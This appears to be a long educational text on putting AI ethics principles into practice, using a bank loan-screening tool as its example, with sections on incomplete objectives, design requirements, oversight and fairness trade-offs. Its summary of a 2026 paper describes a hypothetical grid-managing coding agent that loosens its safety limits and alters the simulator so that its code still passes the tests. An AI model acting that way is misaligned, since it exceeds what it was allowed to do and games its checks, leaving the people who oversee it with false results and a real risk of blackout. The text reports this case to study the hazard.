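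| Weeks on accuracy, fairness and affordability | Value of the listed tasks | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| 5.9, 5.9, 0.2 | 3.55 | 1.94 |
| 5.99, 5.99, 0.02 | 3.58 | −0.33 |
| 5.9999, 5.9999, 0.0002 | 3.58 | −4.93 |

An even split gives the highest total, 3 × ln 4 = 4.16. As the team moves time away from affordability, the listed part rises towards its maximum of 2 × ln 6 = 3.58, but the total falls without limit because ln *c* falls without limit as *c* approaches zero. A manager who saw only the middle column would think the project was going well.

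Early results can be even more misleading. If the team had begun with two weeks each on accuracy and fairness and eight on affordability, the total would have been 3.47. Moving time to the listed tasks would first have raised the total to 4.16 before lowering it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, a person cares about several things and gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. Whichever ones it includes, the person must eventually end up arbitrarily badly off if the following conditions hold.

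- More of each thing is always better, and each uses up some of a limited resource.
- The objective never changes, and the machine eventually pushes it as high as the resource allows.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Formally, for every level of value *u*, the set of states that are possible and worth at least *u* is compact, meaning closed and bounded.
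- At least one omitted thing can fall low enough.

The third condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If it fails, a machine can pursue some incomplete objective to the limit while value keeps returning to an acceptable level. A simpler set of conditions guarantees that the third condition holds. Value and resource use must each be a sum of separate contributions, one for each thing. Each additional unit of a thing must use at least some fixed minimum amount of the resource, and the value gained per unit of resource must shrink towards zero as the amount of that thing grows.

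The bank example meets the general conditions if the three things people care about are ln *a*, ln *b* and ln *c*. These logarithms have no lower limit, even though the weeks cannot fall below zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their theorem with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they reward the system only for the first two. Overall value rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. The same eventually happens whichever two they reward.

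The final condition matters a great deal. If the bank's value were ln(1 + *a*) + ln(1 + *b*) + ln(1 + *c*), ignoring affordability entirely would reduce the total from 4.83 to 3.89, a real but limited loss. In the model, an omission is catastrophic only when the omitted thing can collapse, as a borrower's finances or a community's trust might.

### Two ways to limit the damage

One remedy is to forbid the machine to change anything its objective does not mention. If the team had to spend four weeks on affordability, it could raise the listed part only by dividing the other eight weeks better, and every such gain would also raise the total. But someone would have to protect things that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept is hard to do reliably.

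The other remedy is to revise the objective often. People list whatever currently gives the most value for the resources it needs, let the machine work briefly, and then reassess the list. When the bank's team has spent five weeks on accuracy, five on fairness and two on affordability, an extra day on affordability is worth two and a half times as much as a day on either of the others, so affordability should go on the list.

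Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method improves matters as long as the machine changes the world little between reviews and sacrifices unlisted things only when that helps the listed ones. People must also still be able to change its objective. If the machine can destroy unlisted things for almost no gain, the only safe policy in the model is to switch it off immediately.

In a more recent paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) are less optimistic about fixing objectives in advance. They study machines that maximise a fixed score for outcomes, however they achieve them. In one example, a very capable coding agent manages an electricity grid and is scored on keeping outages low and writing code that passes simulated tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then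 alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The grid now has fewer outages but a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

The engineers could add a rule against each of these tricks once they knew of it. But Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list beforehand. They prove that, under their conditions, a safe score for a sufficiently capable machine would require an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Their main theorem assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about how good any other is. People and machines do generalise from one case to similar ones, so this assumption probably exaggerates the difficulty. They extend the theorem to a simple form of generalisation and expect the problem to remain. They also prove that limiting a machine's capabilities by the right amount can make even a poor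 objective useful.

### How closely do real teams resemble the model?

The model describes most teams poorly. People rarely pursue a list to its limit, and they still care about things it leaves out. The bank's data scientist may worry about borrowers who cannot repay even if no entry mentions them, and a regulator or a newspaper may raise the matter if she doesn't. Many improvements also have no hidden drawback. Deleting payment records that the bank's AI system does not need protects privacy and saves storage. The model applies only once such easy gains have run out and more of one thing means less of another.

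Teams come closer to it when managers turn the entries into numerical targets, tie bonuses or release dates to them, and leave little time for anything else. If the bank rewards its staff for accuracy and for a small gap between women's and men's approval rates, they will probably cut the weeks for checking affordability first.

The closest match is the training of the AI system itself. A training algorithm adjusts a model to improve a score, and it can't make up for what the score leaves out, as a person might by drawing on conscience or professional experience. A broad heading such as societal well-being gives no protection unless someone has built it into the score, placed a separate limit on the system, or kept the power to stop it. The bank could publish a complete list of principles on its website and still train its model to improve a score that omits some of them.

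## How is a principle turned into a design decision?

A principle affects an AI system only once someone has turned it into things that engineers can build or staff can do, such as a screen layout, a time limit or a log entry. In one version of the bank's loan model, the tool estimates how likely each applicant is to default (stop repaying the loan) and flags the riskiest applications. A loan officer then decides whether to lend. The EU requirement of human agency and oversight applies here, but it does not specify whether the officer should see the estimate before reading the application, how long a review should take, or who may overrule the tool.

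### From values to design requirements

In *Design for values*, Van de Poel (2024) describes the three-level values hierarchy he first proposed in 2013. Values, at the top, are the most general descriptions of what is morally desirable. Norms, in the middle, state what it means to respect a value in a particular context. Design requirements, at the bottom, state what the designers have to build. Delft Design for Values (2018) gives one of the original examples, chicken housing. The value is animal welfare, a norm is that hens should have enough living space, and a design requirement could be a minimum floor area for each hen.

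Van de Poel's values are roughly what the EU expert group calls principles. The design requirements in the hierarchy are much more specific than the seven requirements in the EU Guidelines, so an EU requirement such as "human agency and oversight" belongs near the top.

Before specifying a value, designers have to decide what they mean by it. Van de Poel calls this conceptualisation and gives the example of privacy in a health app, whose design depends on the meaning chosen. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete them after a while. If it means control, users need a screen where they can choose who sees what and change those choices later. Privacy can also mean that information should go only where people find it fitting, for example to their doctor but not to their employer. The developers then have to find out what people expect before building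 those expectations into the app.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI also distinguishes three kinds of human oversight in ALTAI. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision. A human on the loop can intervene during the system's design and monitors it once it is running. A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its economic and social effects, and can decide not to use it at all. At the bank, these could be the loan officer, a risk manager who studies each month's refusals, and the board. The group asks teams to tick whichever apply and does not indicate which a loan tool needs. ALTAI's glossary notes that having a human in the loop is in many cases neither possible nor desirable.

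Norms come next. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on digital farming, includes two norms for autonomy: choose the option that supports users' autonomy, and refrain from steering their decisions. The matching design requirements include always showing users the available options and the pros and cons of each. For the loan officer, that could mean a screen with four buttons (approve, refuse, offer a smaller loan, ask for more documents) instead of one labelled "accept recommendation". The guide describes each step as a translation, not a deduction. The word "autonomy" doesn't imply a specific number of buttons, so a designer who chose three could also have translated it correctly.

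Designers can also use the hierarchy in reverse, by starting from an existing feature and asking what purpose it serves. If the bank's software makes officers type a reason whenever they approve a flagged loan, the purpose might be accountability. But if they can refuse one without giving a reason, the feature may really serve to discourage approvals. That aim can shape officers' decisions even if nobody wrote it down.

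### What counts as a good specification?

The philosopher Henry Richardson argued in 1990 that people can often resolve doubts about what to do by making their norms more specific instead of weighing them against each other. He considered weighing arbitrary because it relies on intuition. For example, when a patient refuses a treatment that would help, respect for autonomy seems to conflict with the duty to do good. Doctors can add clauses about whether the patient is competent to decide and how large and certain the benefit is. The two norms may then turn out to be compatible.

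Furlan, in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (2024), sets out Richardson's conditions for one norm to count as a specification of another.

- Whatever satisfies the specific norm also satisfies the general one, when people read both as having no exceptions.
- The specific norm adds substance, for example by stating who should act, when, how or towards whom. Merely creating an exception is not enough.
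- The additions are relevant to the general norm.

Suppose the bank's general norm is that a person should review every refusal. "A trained loan officer should review every refusal before the bank sends it" meets all the conditions. "Officers should receive a monthly report on the tool's accuracy" does not, because the bank could send the report without anyone reviewing a refusal. "A person should review every refusal except in December" only creates an exception, and "a person wearing a tie should review every refusal" adds an irrelevant requirement.

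These conditions rule out bad candidates but do not rank the good ones. The bank could have one officer spend ten minutes on each refusal, or two officers spend five minutes each. Both rules specify the norm correctly. Beauchamp's test of fit with other accepted norms can sometimes decide between them. If the bank already requires two signatures on large payments because one person can overlook a mistake, the test favours two officers.

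This helps only when the other norms agree. Like Beauchamp's critics, Furlan thinks that supporters of specification have yet to produce a successful method for comparing rival versions. Furlan cites the bioethicist Robert Veatch, who thinks that specifying conflicting principles seems to imply that people can rank them within a limited domain. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) makes the related argument that specifying a principle always appeals to human goods and evils and therefore requires a theory of the good. The bank would need at least part of such a theory to decide whether an extra day's wait is worse for applicants than a higher risk of a wrong refusal.

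Furlan also sees a contradiction in Richardson's account. The specific norm has to satisfy the general one completely, yet Richardson expects specification to resolve conflicts by changing the content of people's norms. For example, if the bank's officers cannot keep up with the reviews, it might limit the norm to refusals of loans above €5,000. This would weaken the norm, because the bank would no longer review every refusal. Weakening a norm may be sensible, and much of the contradiction disappears if people treat it as a separate step that needs its own justification. In practice, weakening is easy to mistake for specification because both make the text longer.

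### Six decisions about the loan tool

Suppose the bank receives 600 applications a day and the tool flags 90 of them. The table lists six design decisions the bank makes to apply the principle of human agency and oversight. The bank's choices are reasonable, but the principle also allows the alternatives.

| Decision | The bank's choice | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Who oversees the tool | An officer decides each application under review | A manager monitors refusals every week |
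| Which applications a person reviews | The 90 flagged ones and 30 others, picked at random | All 600 |
| When the officer sees the estimate | After noting a first view | At the start |
| How the bank protects time for reviews | No officer reviews more than 30 applications a day | Every review lasts at least ten minutes |
| Who may override the tool | Any trained officer, in either direction | Only a branch manager |
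| What the bank logs | The estimate, the model version, the officer's first view, the decision and the reasons | The decision alone |

A ten-minute review of all 600 applications would take 100 hours a day, or 20 officers if each has five hours for reviews. Reviewing only the flagged applications would take 15 hours and three officers. But the tool also makes mistakes about people it does not flag, some of whom will get loans they cannot repay. Adding a random sample of 30 unflagged applications would raise the work to 20 hours and four officers, and give the bank a chance to notice such mistakes. Before choosing, the bank has to decide whether oversight should protect people from wrong refusals, harmful approvals, or both.

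When the officer should see the tool's estimate depends on whether oversight means giving a second opinion or checking the tool's work, which the principle does not settle. An officer who sees the estimate first can work faster and concentrate on whatever raised the risk. But people tend to stay close to the first figure they see, an effect psychologists call anchoring, so the officer may read the application as confirming the estimate. Recording a judgement before seeing the estimate takes longer, and the officer may then defend a poor judgement out of pride. But it gives the bank an independent opinion and a record of how often the tool changes officers' minds.

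A review amounts to oversight only if the officer thinks about the case, and no software can measure that directly. The bank therefore has to operationalise its norm, which means choosing something it can build, measure or check to stand for the norm. A ten-minute minimum per file is easy to enforce, but an officer can meet it by leaving the file open without reading it. A daily limit on the number of files lets officers spend three minutes on one and 20 on another, but it does not ensure that they use the time well.

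An officer might override the tool by approving an application it flagged or refusing one it passed. A bank worried about bad debts may be tempted to make only refusals easy. Requiring a manager's signature for overrides prevents favours to friends, but it also makes agreeing with the tool the easiest option. The bank must again decide how much to trust officers compared with the tool.

A full log lets an auditor see whether officers really exercise their own judgement. It also lets managers rank officers by how often they disagree with the tool, which would discourage disagreement. The bank therefore has to decide who may read the log and for what purpose, as well as what goes into it. (Keeping more records may also conflict with the privacy requirement.)

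All six decisions concern the bank's staff. Agency also involves decisions about applicants, such as whether the bank should tell people about the tool before they apply or only after refusing them.

### The step that guidance leaves out

Published guidance often leaves out decisions like these. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, examined three sets of instructions for applying AI principles in military projects, two from the US Department of Defense and one from an Australian defence research organisation. They argue that efforts to turn principles into guidelines and tools have neglected an intermediate step, working out the ethical requirements that the guidance should serve. One of the US documents, for example, includes a question about whether the team has identified its end users, stakeholders and responsible mission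 owners. A team can answer this only if it has a way of deciding who counts as a stakeholder, and the document doesn't provide one.

In their view, this leaves hard ethical judgements to researchers, developers and operators who may lack the expertise to make them. The same can happen at the bank, where a data scientist who arranges the fields on the officer's screen decides what oversight means, perhaps without noticing.

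Blanchard and colleagues identify five choices that shape any such guidance. Each would come up with the loan tool.

- The model of the AI lifecycle. Oversight could begin when the team selects its training data, or only when officers start to use the tool.
- The scope of stakeholder involvement. The bank could consult its officers alone, or refused applicants as well.
- The goals of accountability. The aim might be to find out who made a mistake or to prevent the next one.
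- The auditing requirements. Auditors could count overrides, or also interview the officers who made them.
- The mechanisms for transparency and traceability. A technical log suits an auditor, but an applicant needs an explanation in plain language.

They warn that measuring compliance only with numbers is likely to produce superficial compliance. The bank could report that officers override 10% of flags and still not know whether those are the right flags to override.

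Blanchard and colleagues leave the answers to each organisation and its stakeholders. They accept that detailed guidance helps with one kind of case, while general guidance supports consistent decisions across many. This partly excuses the writers of general guidance, since no ministry can foresee every project. But someone still has to decide what each principle is meant to achieve in a given project. At the bank, the credit committee could decide in advance what oversight is for, so that the data scientist doesn't have to decide alone while writing code.

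### Instruments for the translation

A team can start from existing advice. Ryan and Stahl, in *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users* (2021), sorted the advice from 91 guidelines under 11 principles and rephrased it as instructions for organisations that develop or use AI. Under transparency, the instructions say that the bank should document how its AI makes decisions and be able to reproduce them for an audit, and that organisations in high-stakes fields should reconsider using AI whose workings nobody can inspect. This is more specific than the word "transparency", but the bank still has to decide what the officer sees on the screen. Ryan and Stahl collected these instructions without endorsing them or checking that they are consistent, so a team may find two that conflict.

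In ALTAI, the High-Level Expert Group on AI says its questions on human agency cover uses such as financial risk analysis. The group recommends completing the list with a mixed team that includes data scientists, lawyers, managers and the front-line staff who will work with the system. The table applies five questions to the loan tool.

| Question, in short | What the bank could answer | What stays open |
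|---|---|---|
| Could users over-rely on the system, and are there procedures to avoid this? | Officers note a first view before they see the estimate | How much agreement with the tool is too much |
| Have the people who oversee it had specific training? | Officers take a two-day course | What they must be able to do afterwards |
| Is there a procedure for results with a low confidence score? | The tool marks uncertain estimates | How uncertain an estimate must be |
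| Does the team log decisions adequately? | The log includes the model version and the reasons | Who may read the log, and for how long the bank keeps it |
| Does the system have redress by design? | A refused applicant can ask for another officer | Whether that officer sees the earlier decision |

"Redress by design" means planning, from the design phase onwards, how to detect and correct wrong decisions, including those made by a system that is working perfectly. The idea is useful to the bank because a model can work exactly as intended and still refuse a loan to someone who would have repaid it.

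The wording of a question can also settle a choice without anyone noticing. The High-Level Expert Group on AI introduces its questions on explainability by saying that people affected by a decision must, as far as possible, be able to understand it so that they can contest it. But the question itself is whether the team has explained the decision to "the users", and ALTAI uses a separate word, "subjects", for the people affected. The bank could therefore truthfully answer yes if it explained every flag to its officers but nothing to its applicants.

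Organisations may also add questions or use only those they consider relevant, so two banks could complete ALTAI by answering different questions. In a disclaimer, the High-Level Expert Group on AI states that its members "do not offer any guarantee as to the compliance of an AI system" that a team has assessed with the list.

In *Implementing AI ethics*, Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025) add graded answers to the questions. They developed their VPCIO model (values, principles, criteria, indicators and observables) for a robot that searches for radiation hazards, extending an earlier model by Hallensleben and colleagues. One branch of the model runs as follows.

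- Value: well-being.
- Principle: enhancing autonomy.
- Criterion: enhancing human decision-making.
- Indicator: "Does the system encourage the user to make decisions?"
- Observables: seven possible answers, which earn grades from A to G.

For the robot, an A means that the operator gets all the relevant information, that the system does not push the operator towards any option, and that choosing an option the system did not suggest is as easy as choosing one it did. The bank can check its own software for the last of these. If refusing a flagged loan takes one click, and approving it takes a written reason and a manager's signature, the software does not qualify for an A.

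The model then combines the grades into one letter for each value, on a label like a fridge's energy-efficiency label. How to combine them is itself an ethical choice. Martin and colleagues invent a case in which the robot gets a D for its protection against attacks, although its use requires at least a C, so the criterion also gets a D. If the failure limits only that criterion's grade, better grades elsewhere raise well-being to a B, but if it also limits the value's grade, well-being gets a D.

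Martin and colleagues think the right rule depends on the use. In another invented case, a robot detects 50% of people of colour and 95% of other people. Since it may have to find people in mortal danger, they think this failure should determine its overall grade. They allow that a face-swapping app for private entertainment, which works worse when the two faces differ in skin tone, might keep a better overall grade if its maker discloses the low grade for non-discrimination. The loan tool seems closer to the robot, since a wrong refusal can deprive a family of a home. They assume that a separate body defines which failures determine the overall grade. This safeguard is important because a bank that set the rule for its own label could turn a D into a B.

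Software engineers also pass on design decisions as design patterns. A pattern describes a recurring problem, a solution that has worked before, the circumstances that suit it, and its side effects. Two common patterns would fit the loan tool. In a shadow deployment, a new model runs alongside the existing process but nobody acts on its results, so the bank could compare three months of flags with its officers' decisions before the tool affected any applicant. A circuit breaker cuts off a component that fails too often. The bank could program the tool to stop flagging and send every application to an officer on any day when officers override more than 18 of the 90 flags.

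Unlike a checklist, a pattern gives a team something it can build. The team still has to choose the numbers. For example, a circuit breaker set to trip after 85 overrides would probably never trip.

### Starting from the people affected

All these instruments start from principles that somebody else has chosen. Designers can also start from the people who will use a system or live with its results. In value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues have developed since the 1980s, designers look for direct stakeholders, who interact with the technology, and indirect stakeholders, who do not but may still be affected, as Van de Poel explains. Loan officers are direct stakeholders of the bank's tool. Indirect stakeholders include applicants who never touch the software, relatives who guarantee a loan, and shopkeepers in a district where the bank stops lending.

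Van de Poel lists 17 methods from this tradition, including interviews about people's values and scenarios that explore a technology's effects. In one method, designers look for "value dams", features that some stakeholders strongly oppose, and "value flows", features that most stakeholders want. Applicants might strongly oppose any use of their pharmacy payments. They might also want to see the income figure the tool used and correct it before the officer decides. A team working from "human oversight" could easily miss the applicants' wish to correct the figure, because the phrase suggests that staff, not applicants, will catch the tool's mistakes.

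People sometimes want things that are not worth pursuing. Van de Poel notes that some people think it important to treat others differently because of their gender or race, which does not make discrimination morally valuable. Designers therefore have to examine the values that stakeholders express, for example by deliberating with them, and stay open to values that nobody has mentioned. Powerful stakeholders may also keep the concerns of marginalised people and future generations from being considered. Asking stakeholders can therefore miss important values, since it mostly identifies those the participants think of. The bank would be unlikely to hear about the pay of the workers who labelled its data unless it invited some of them.

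IEEE 7000, a standard that the engineers' association IEEE published in 2021, makes eliciting values part of a fixed procedure. A team studies how people will use the system, elicits and ranks values, derives ethical requirements from them, and builds these requirements into the design. To find the values, the team applies several ethical theories to the system.

*Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022), an empirical study from the Vienna University of Economics and Business, concludes that different moral theories encourage different perspectives on a specific technology, so values in design should be grounded in more than one theory. The loan tool shows why this is plausible. A team thinking about consequences will probably notice defaults and lost homes. Thinking about character might lead it to consider loan officers who lose the habit of judging for themselves.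 Thinking about duties raises the question of whether the bank owes all applicants a hearing, even those it is certain to refuse. An analysis of consequences could easily miss that concern, because the hearing would not change the decision.

A value learned from interviews still has to be made specific, just like a principle from a list. If an officer tells an interviewer that she fears losing her judgement, the bank still has to decide whether she sees the estimate first. It makes sense to use both methods, because a list can remind the bank of people who are absent from the interviews, and interviews can reveal what the list's writers did not think of. The High-Level Expert Group on AI combines them in its fairness questions by asking whether the team considered other definitions of fairness and consulted the affected communities about the correct one.

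### Testing the translation

A team can translate a principle carefully and still build something that does not serve it, so Van de Poel includes prototypes in the design process. Designers check whether a prototype realises the intended value when people use it properly, and what happens when they use it in unexpected ways.

The bank could test its decision about when to show the estimate. It would take 200 old applications with known outcomes, attach misleading estimates to 40 of them, and randomly divide its officers into two groups. One group would see the estimate at the start, and the other would see it after noting a first view. If the first group caught 12 of the 40 errors and the second caught 26, the bank would have a good reason to accept the slower process. If both caught about 20, the extra step would probably not be worth the time. The bank would still have to decide for itself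 that the purpose of oversight is to catch the tool's mistakes, but the experiment could then show which screen helps officers do so.

Some problems appear only after launch, so Van de Poel also recommends continued monitoring. The meaning of a value can shift as people get used to a technology. People found Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, intrusive even when the wearer was not recording, which led critics to think about the privacy of physical spaces as well as of information. Habits also change. After a year with the loan tool, officers might type "no concerns" as their first view on every application, just to reach the estimate. The log would still contain a first view for every review, so the bank would discover the problem only if someone read the entries.

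## What do practitioners do when two requirements conflict?

Two requirements on a list can call for different designs, even when a team has specified each one carefully. For example, a bank's full log of loan decisions supports accountability by helping auditors, but it weakens privacy by holding personal data that the bank could otherwise delete. A list without priorities doesn't settle how long to keep the log, so two people who know the same facts can read the list and disagree.

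### Seven requirements of equal importance

The EU expert group gave all seven requirements equal importance and wrote that tensions have "no fixed solution". Equal importance could mean that a team may not ignore any of the seven. That is sensible but does not help with the log, since the bank already takes both privacy and accountability seriously. Equal importance could also mean that a gain on one requirement makes up for an equal loss on another. The bank would then have to know how many months of stored data are as bad as one mistake that auditors miss, and the EU Guidelines contain no scale for comparing them.

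The group makes an exception for absolute rights, such as human dignity, which nobody may trade away. This does not settle the matter either, because people who disagree about the log can have the same disagreement about whether it violates applicants' dignity or merely intrudes on their privacy.

Blanchard and colleagues compare AI principles to constitutional principles, which are also likely to conflict in particular cases and do not determine how to resolve the conflict. They want guidance to specify how practitioners should prioritise AI principles in a given case.

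### A conflict inside fairness

Different definitions of a single requirement can also conflict. Suppose that 50% of the applicants in group A would default on a loan, compared with 20% in group B. The bank wants the tool it uses to flag likely defaulters to be fair in three ways. The same share of flagged applicants should be actual defaulters in both groups, the tool should miss the same share of defaulters in both, and applicants who would repay should be equally likely to be flagged in both.

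The tool cannot do all three. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives this from a relation that holds within any group:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- *p*, the prevalence, is the share of the group who would default.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged applicants who would default.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of defaulters whom the tool fails to flag.
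- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of good payers whom the tool flags.

The relation follows from counting. The tool correctly flags a share (1 − FNR) of the defaulters. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so if 80% of flags are correct, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of good payers gives the false positive rate.

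If, in both groups, 80% of flags are correct and the tool misses 20% of defaulters, the formula gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B. The table shows the same result for 1,000 applicants from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Defaulters the tool flags | 400 | 160 |
| Defaulters the tool misses | 100 | 40 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
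| Good payers the tool flags | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Share of good payers flagged | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

A good payer in group A is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group B, although the tool's flags are equally reliable in both groups. If the bank calls the tool fair and a rejected applicant from group A calls it unfair, both are correct.

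The bank could lower group A's false positive rate to 5% and keep 80% of flags correct, but the tool could then flag only 125 people in group A and would catch only 100 of its 500 defaulters. Alternatively, the bank could equalise both error rates and let the share of correct flags differ between groups. The easiest way would be to flag another 120 good payers in group B, which would raise its false positive rate to 20%. Only half of group B's flags would then be correct, and nobody in group A would be better off. Chouldechova thinks that letting this share differ, for example by using a different cutoff score for each group, may still be the best approach in some cases.

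### Which conflicts could better data or design remove?

Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, distinguish strict trade-offs, where getting more of one value always means giving up some of another, from conflicts that exist only because of current technology or social conditions. The conflict within fairness is strict as long as the groups default at different rates and some flags are wrong. It follows from arithmetic, so loan officers working without software would face it too.

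Better data could still make the conflict less serious. If 95% of flags were correct and the tool still missed 20% of defaulters, it would wrongly flag about 4.2% of good payers in group A and 1.1% in group B. The ratio would remain four to one, but the gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to about three. The bank might also be able to change the default rates. If group A defaults more often partly because the bank charges it higher interest, cheaper loans would narrow the difference.

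The recorded rates can also be wrong. Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether criminal defendants in the United States will reoffend. Police solve only some crimes, so the data can count people who reoffended but weren't caught as not reoffending. The bank has a similar problem, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

COMPAS also provides a measured example of conflict between two different requirements, fairness and accuracy (which the EU Guidelines place under technical robustness and safety). In data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants reoffended within two years, compared with 39% of white defendants. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Chouldechova calculated that to remove this difference while keeping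 the labels equally reliable for both groups, at about 59% correct, the tool would have had to miss around 70% of the Black defendants who did reoffend. It would miss considerably fewer if the labels' reliability could differ even slightly between the groups.

Privacy can conflict with accuracy too, especially for small groups. Suppose the bank protects its customers by randomly raising or lowering each group's count of defaults, typically by about ten. In a group of 10,000 people with 2,000 defaults, this changes the default rate from 20% to about 20.1% or 19.9%. In a group of 100 with 20 defaults, it changes the rate to about 30% or 10%. The bank could reduce the problem by collecting data on more people from the small group, or perhaps by finding a method that protects privacy with smaller changes, so the conflict depends partly on the system's design.

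Other pairs of requirements conflict less, or even support each other. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) compiles ten notable interactions, including the familiar one in which a more accurate system is harder to explain. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2024) summarises these interactions and classes privacy and robustness as supporting each other.

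### Studying tensions instead of listing principles

Whittlestone and colleagues propose that people working on AI ethics should concentrate on such tensions instead of writing more lists. They argue that almost everyone can agree that AI should benefit humanity, but that people start to disagree when they consider specific cases. When Google DeepMind worked with the Royal Free Hospital in London, for example, the aim of detecting acute kidney injury early conflicted with the privacy of patients' records. People who compare many such cases could learn which solutions work and write more useful standards.

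They suggest starting with four tensions.

- Using data to improve services may threaten privacy and autonomy.
- More accurate predictions may come at the expense of fair and equal treatment.
- Personalised services may weaken solidarity and citizenship.
- Automation may make life more convenient but deprive people of skills and activities that give them dignity.

This proposal has a practical advantage over a list of principles, because it directs research towards conflicts that might be removable. The bank's team would look for a way to audit decisions without storing names, instead of arguing about whether accountability matters more than privacy. Where a trade-off is strict, someone still has to choose between the requirements. The proposal also doesn't make a list exhaustive, and Whittlestone and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every tension. Seven requirements already form 21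 pairs, each pair can conflict in many ways, and the pairs leave out the conflict within fairness.

### Five ways to decide

Suppose the bank is choosing between two models. Model 1 uses applicants' full payment histories, and the team scores it 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for privacy. Model 2 uses only income and debts, and the team scores it 0.7 for both accuracy and privacy.

The simplest method is to rank the requirements. If privacy ranks first, the bank picks Model 2. But the bank would then have to accept any loss of accuracy, however large, for the slightest gain in privacy. Sanderson and colleagues add that organisations may rank first whatever is cheapest to build, and they associate this approach with ethics washing, a show of concern for ethics that changes little.

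The bank could instead give each requirement a weight and add up the weighted scores. With equal weights, Model 1 gets 0.65 and Model 2 gets 0.70. If accuracy counts for 70% and privacy for 30%, Model 1 wins by 0.75 to 0.70. Even with equal weights, an assessor who scored Model 1's privacy at 0.6 would reverse the result. Whittlestone and colleagues object that values are vague and hard to quantify, and that numbers often hide judgements about them. The bank's board might see only the totals and never learn that the choice depended on one person's opinion of payment histories.

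With thresholds, practitioners don't have to add up unlike things. The bank could require that its tool wrongly flag at most 5% of good payers and miss at most 20% of defaulters in each group. But someone has to choose those numbers, and choosing 5% over 10% already settles much of the conflict. The thresholds may also be impossible to meet together. In group A, the tool would have to catch 400 defaulters with no more than 25 wrong flags, so about 94% of its flags would have to be correct. If the best available tool reaches only 80%, the bank must either give up the tool or relax a threshold, and the thresholds do not determine which.

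Red lines rule out some options. A ban on using health data would stop the bank from inferring illness from pharmacy payments, even if doing so made the model more accurate. The main objection to red lines is that they apply no matter what people lose by obeying them. A UK House of Lords committee wrote that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on a person's life unless the system can fully explain its decisions. Whittlestone and colleagues reply that some algorithms diagnose illness more accurately than doctors but may be unable to give such an explanation, and that patients might reasonably accept them. Narrower red lines, such as companies' promises not to develop autonomous weapons, are easier to defend and enforce, but they settle few conflicts.

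The last method is to deliberate with the people affected and document the reasons for the decision. Beauchamp and Childress, whose medical principles AI4People adapted, give six conditions for overriding one principle in favour of another. Sanderson and colleagues apply these conditions to AI.

1. There are stronger reasons for the favoured principle than for the other.
2. Overriding the other principle has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose.
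3. No morally better alternative exists.
4. The infringement is as small as the purpose allows.
5. The team minimises its bad effects.
6. The team treats everyone affected impartially.

These conditions would improve the bank's log. If auditors can do their work with customer numbers, storing names fails the fourth condition. If they finish within a year, keeping the log for ten years fails it too. But two teams can follow the same procedure and reach different answers. One might choose the model with the greatest total benefit, and another the model that is best for the worst-off applicants. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions leave this choice to the developers' judgement.

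Involving the people affected can make that judgement fairer, but it is difficult in practice. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found that companies now consult users more often, but usually after finalising the core features. Companies also struggle to recruit people from marginalised groups, partly because of restrictions on collecting demographic data. Those restrictions protect privacy, so the bank may face one conflict between requirements while trying to resolve another.

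Combining these methods is better than using any one alone. The bank can use a few red lines and thresholds to exclude the worst options, then deliberate about the rest and publish its reasons. Applicants and regulators could then at least see which loss the bank accepted and challenge that choice.

### Whose priorities?

Any ranking or set of weights reflects somebody's priorities. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) compared the priorities of AI practitioners, crowdworkers (who do small paid tasks online, such as labelling data) and a sample matched to the US population. After removing inattentive respondents, they had 140 practitioners, 607 crowdworkers and 516 members of the public.

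Members of the public and practitioners each picked the five most important of 12 values. Among the public, 76% chose safety, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, dignity, inclusiveness and solidarity more often. When asked about specific systems, practitioners also rated the values as less important, on average, than the public did.

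The researchers then asked what developers should do when two values conflict. All three groups put safety before autonomy and transparency, and most respondents put privacy before performance and fairness. People were most divided over fairness and performance. The public split almost evenly between the two, while practitioners leaned further towards fairness. The choice also depended on the use, with respondents favouring performance in a medical system that predicts disease but fairness in a bank's system that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan.

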